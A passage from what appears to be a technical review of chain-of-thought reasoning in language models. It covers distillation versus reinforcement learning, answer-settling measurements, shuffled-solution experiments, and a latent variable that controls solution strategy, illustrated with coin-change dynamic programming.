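Fu and colleagues' other comparison is better evidence against distillation. They trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter base model on the same dataset, one by distillation and the other by reinforcement learning, then added irrelevant facts to mathematics problems, such as "given that $a=7$ and $b=-5$". The distilled model was more accurate than the other on the original problems but less accurate on the altered ones. It had evidently learned to rely more on features irrelevant to the solution. A strategy experiment should therefore include irrelevant coins or facts and check that the patch has the same effect when they are present.

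*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's answer was settled before it wrote anything. DeepSeek's students changed their initial answers in 65% of cases after writing out their reasoning, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained by reinforcement learning. The tasks included commonsense questions, law-school admission questions and graduate-level science. The students also started out less certain, which makes a change more likely whatever the text contains.

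*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a medical model before and after distillation. The probability that the model assigned to its eventual answer before it began reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and the answer settled after an average of 1.69 steps instead of 1.35. Distillation therefore made the model less likely to have chosen its answer in advance, but the answer still tended to settle very early in the solution.

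An answer can depend on the text without the model carrying out a procedure. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave models finished solutions to multiple-choice questions and altered the text before asking for the answer. In one setting with 1,500 questions, accuracy was:

| Text given to the model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No solution | 49.9 |
| All words shuffled | 69.6 |
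| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 |
| Intact solution | 84.2 |

Copying did not explain the result, because removing the sentences that stated the answer lowered the score by at most half a point. The models apparently collected evidence from short phrases and relied little on the order of the steps. Li and colleagues found that training on solutions with shuffled steps removed the benefit of distillation. The order of steps can therefore matter a great deal for learning to write solutions, even if it matters very little for reading an answer out of a finished one.

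To test execution, the experimenter can plant an error whose consequence the recurrence determines. With coins 1, 9 and 10, the last entry of the table for the amount 18 is

$$f(18) = 1 + \min\{f(17),\,f(9),\,f(8)\} = 1+\min\{8,\,1,\,8\} = 2.$$

Suppose the experimenter changes the written value of $f(9)$ from 1 to 4 and stops the text just before the last entry. A student that uses the table for dynamic programming should now write 5, which differs from both the true minimum of 2 and the greedy answer of 9. Changing only $f(5)$ should leave the last entry at 2, because the calculation does not use $f(5)$. If the student writes 2 in both cases, it got the answer in some other way.

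### A variable that controls the strategy

Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark of parseable solutions has six families of tasks, with three strategies each. For example, a model can sort a list by bubble sort, insertion sort or merge sort, or solve $3x+6=21$ by subtracting first or dividing first. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on these solutions. The resulting base models resembled students of a teacher that uses several strategies.

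Linear probes recovered the strategy best at positions where the text displayed steps specific to it. Altabaa and Lafferty then added a variable $z$ that was meant to control the strategy. One part of the new model, the router $r$, chooses $z$ after reading the problem $x$. Another, the generator $g$, writes the solution $y$ given both. Together they should reproduce the base model's distribution:

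$$p(y\mid x) \approx \int r(z\mid x)\,g(y\mid x,z)\,dz.$$

Standard training for such models rewards reproducing this distribution well. But the generator starts as a copy of the base model, which already produces the right distribution without $z$. Ignoring $z$, so that $g(y\mid x,z)=p(y\mid x)$ for every $z$, is therefore optimal. The trained models did much the same. They wrote valid solutions, but the strategy they used had little to do with $z$, even though the base model's hidden states contained the strategy.

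The revised training objective gives more weight to tokens that the base model finds hard to predict. These tend to be the points where strategies diverge. Suppose a 100-token solution begins with a word that has a probability of 0.5, because it depends on the strategy, and every later token has a probability of 0.99. Weights proportional to $-\log p$ give the first token

$$\frac{-\ln 0.5}{-\ln 0.5 - 99\ln 0.99} \approx \frac{0.69}{0.69+0.99} \approx 41\%$$

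of the total weight, compared with 1% if all tokens count equally. The generator can then reduce its loss considerably by using $z$ to predict that word. With this objective, $z$ came to control the strategy and the solutions remained valid. Giving more weight to easily predicted tokens weakened the control, as the explanation would predict.

Altabaa and Lafferty's two criteria for a strategy variable, a change of strategy within a problem and a stable meaning across problems, apply equally to a patch. They measured the second by taking a value of $z$ that the router had chosen for one problem, using it to write solutions $Y$ and $Y'$ to that problem and a related one, and calculating

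$$\Pr[\text{strategy}(Y)=\text{strategy}(Y')].$$

With three equally common strategies, a model that ignored $z$ would score one third. A model that always used merge sort would score 1, and all its solutions could be valid, so the score needs to appear alongside the share of solutions that use each strategy.

A variable can meet the first criterion perfectly and fail the second. Suppose $z=1$ means greedy on half of the coin problems and dynamic programming on the other half, while $z=0$ means the opposite. Changing $z$ always switches the strategy, but $z$ alone carries no information about which strategy the model will use. One can test a patch against the second criterion by inserting one donor state into many problems and checking whether the student follows the donor's strategy on all of them.

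In the models trained on all six families, the same region of $z$ stood for different strategies in different families. The strategies were linearly separable in $z$ once the task was known, but not across the pooled tasks. A variable can therefore control the strategy even when the strategies are not linearly separable in it across tasks. An added variable can also go unused even when the strategy is decodable from the hidden states.

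Altabaa and Lafferty's experiment shows that training can create a variable that controls the strategy. They did not patch the base model's own decodable states, so the experiment does not show whether the base model used those states to choose a strategy. All the strategies in a family also lead to the same final answer, so only the steps can reveal a switch. An experimenter who added coin problems of the form $1$, $m$, $m+1$ could check the parsed steps against an answer that only one of the strategies gives.
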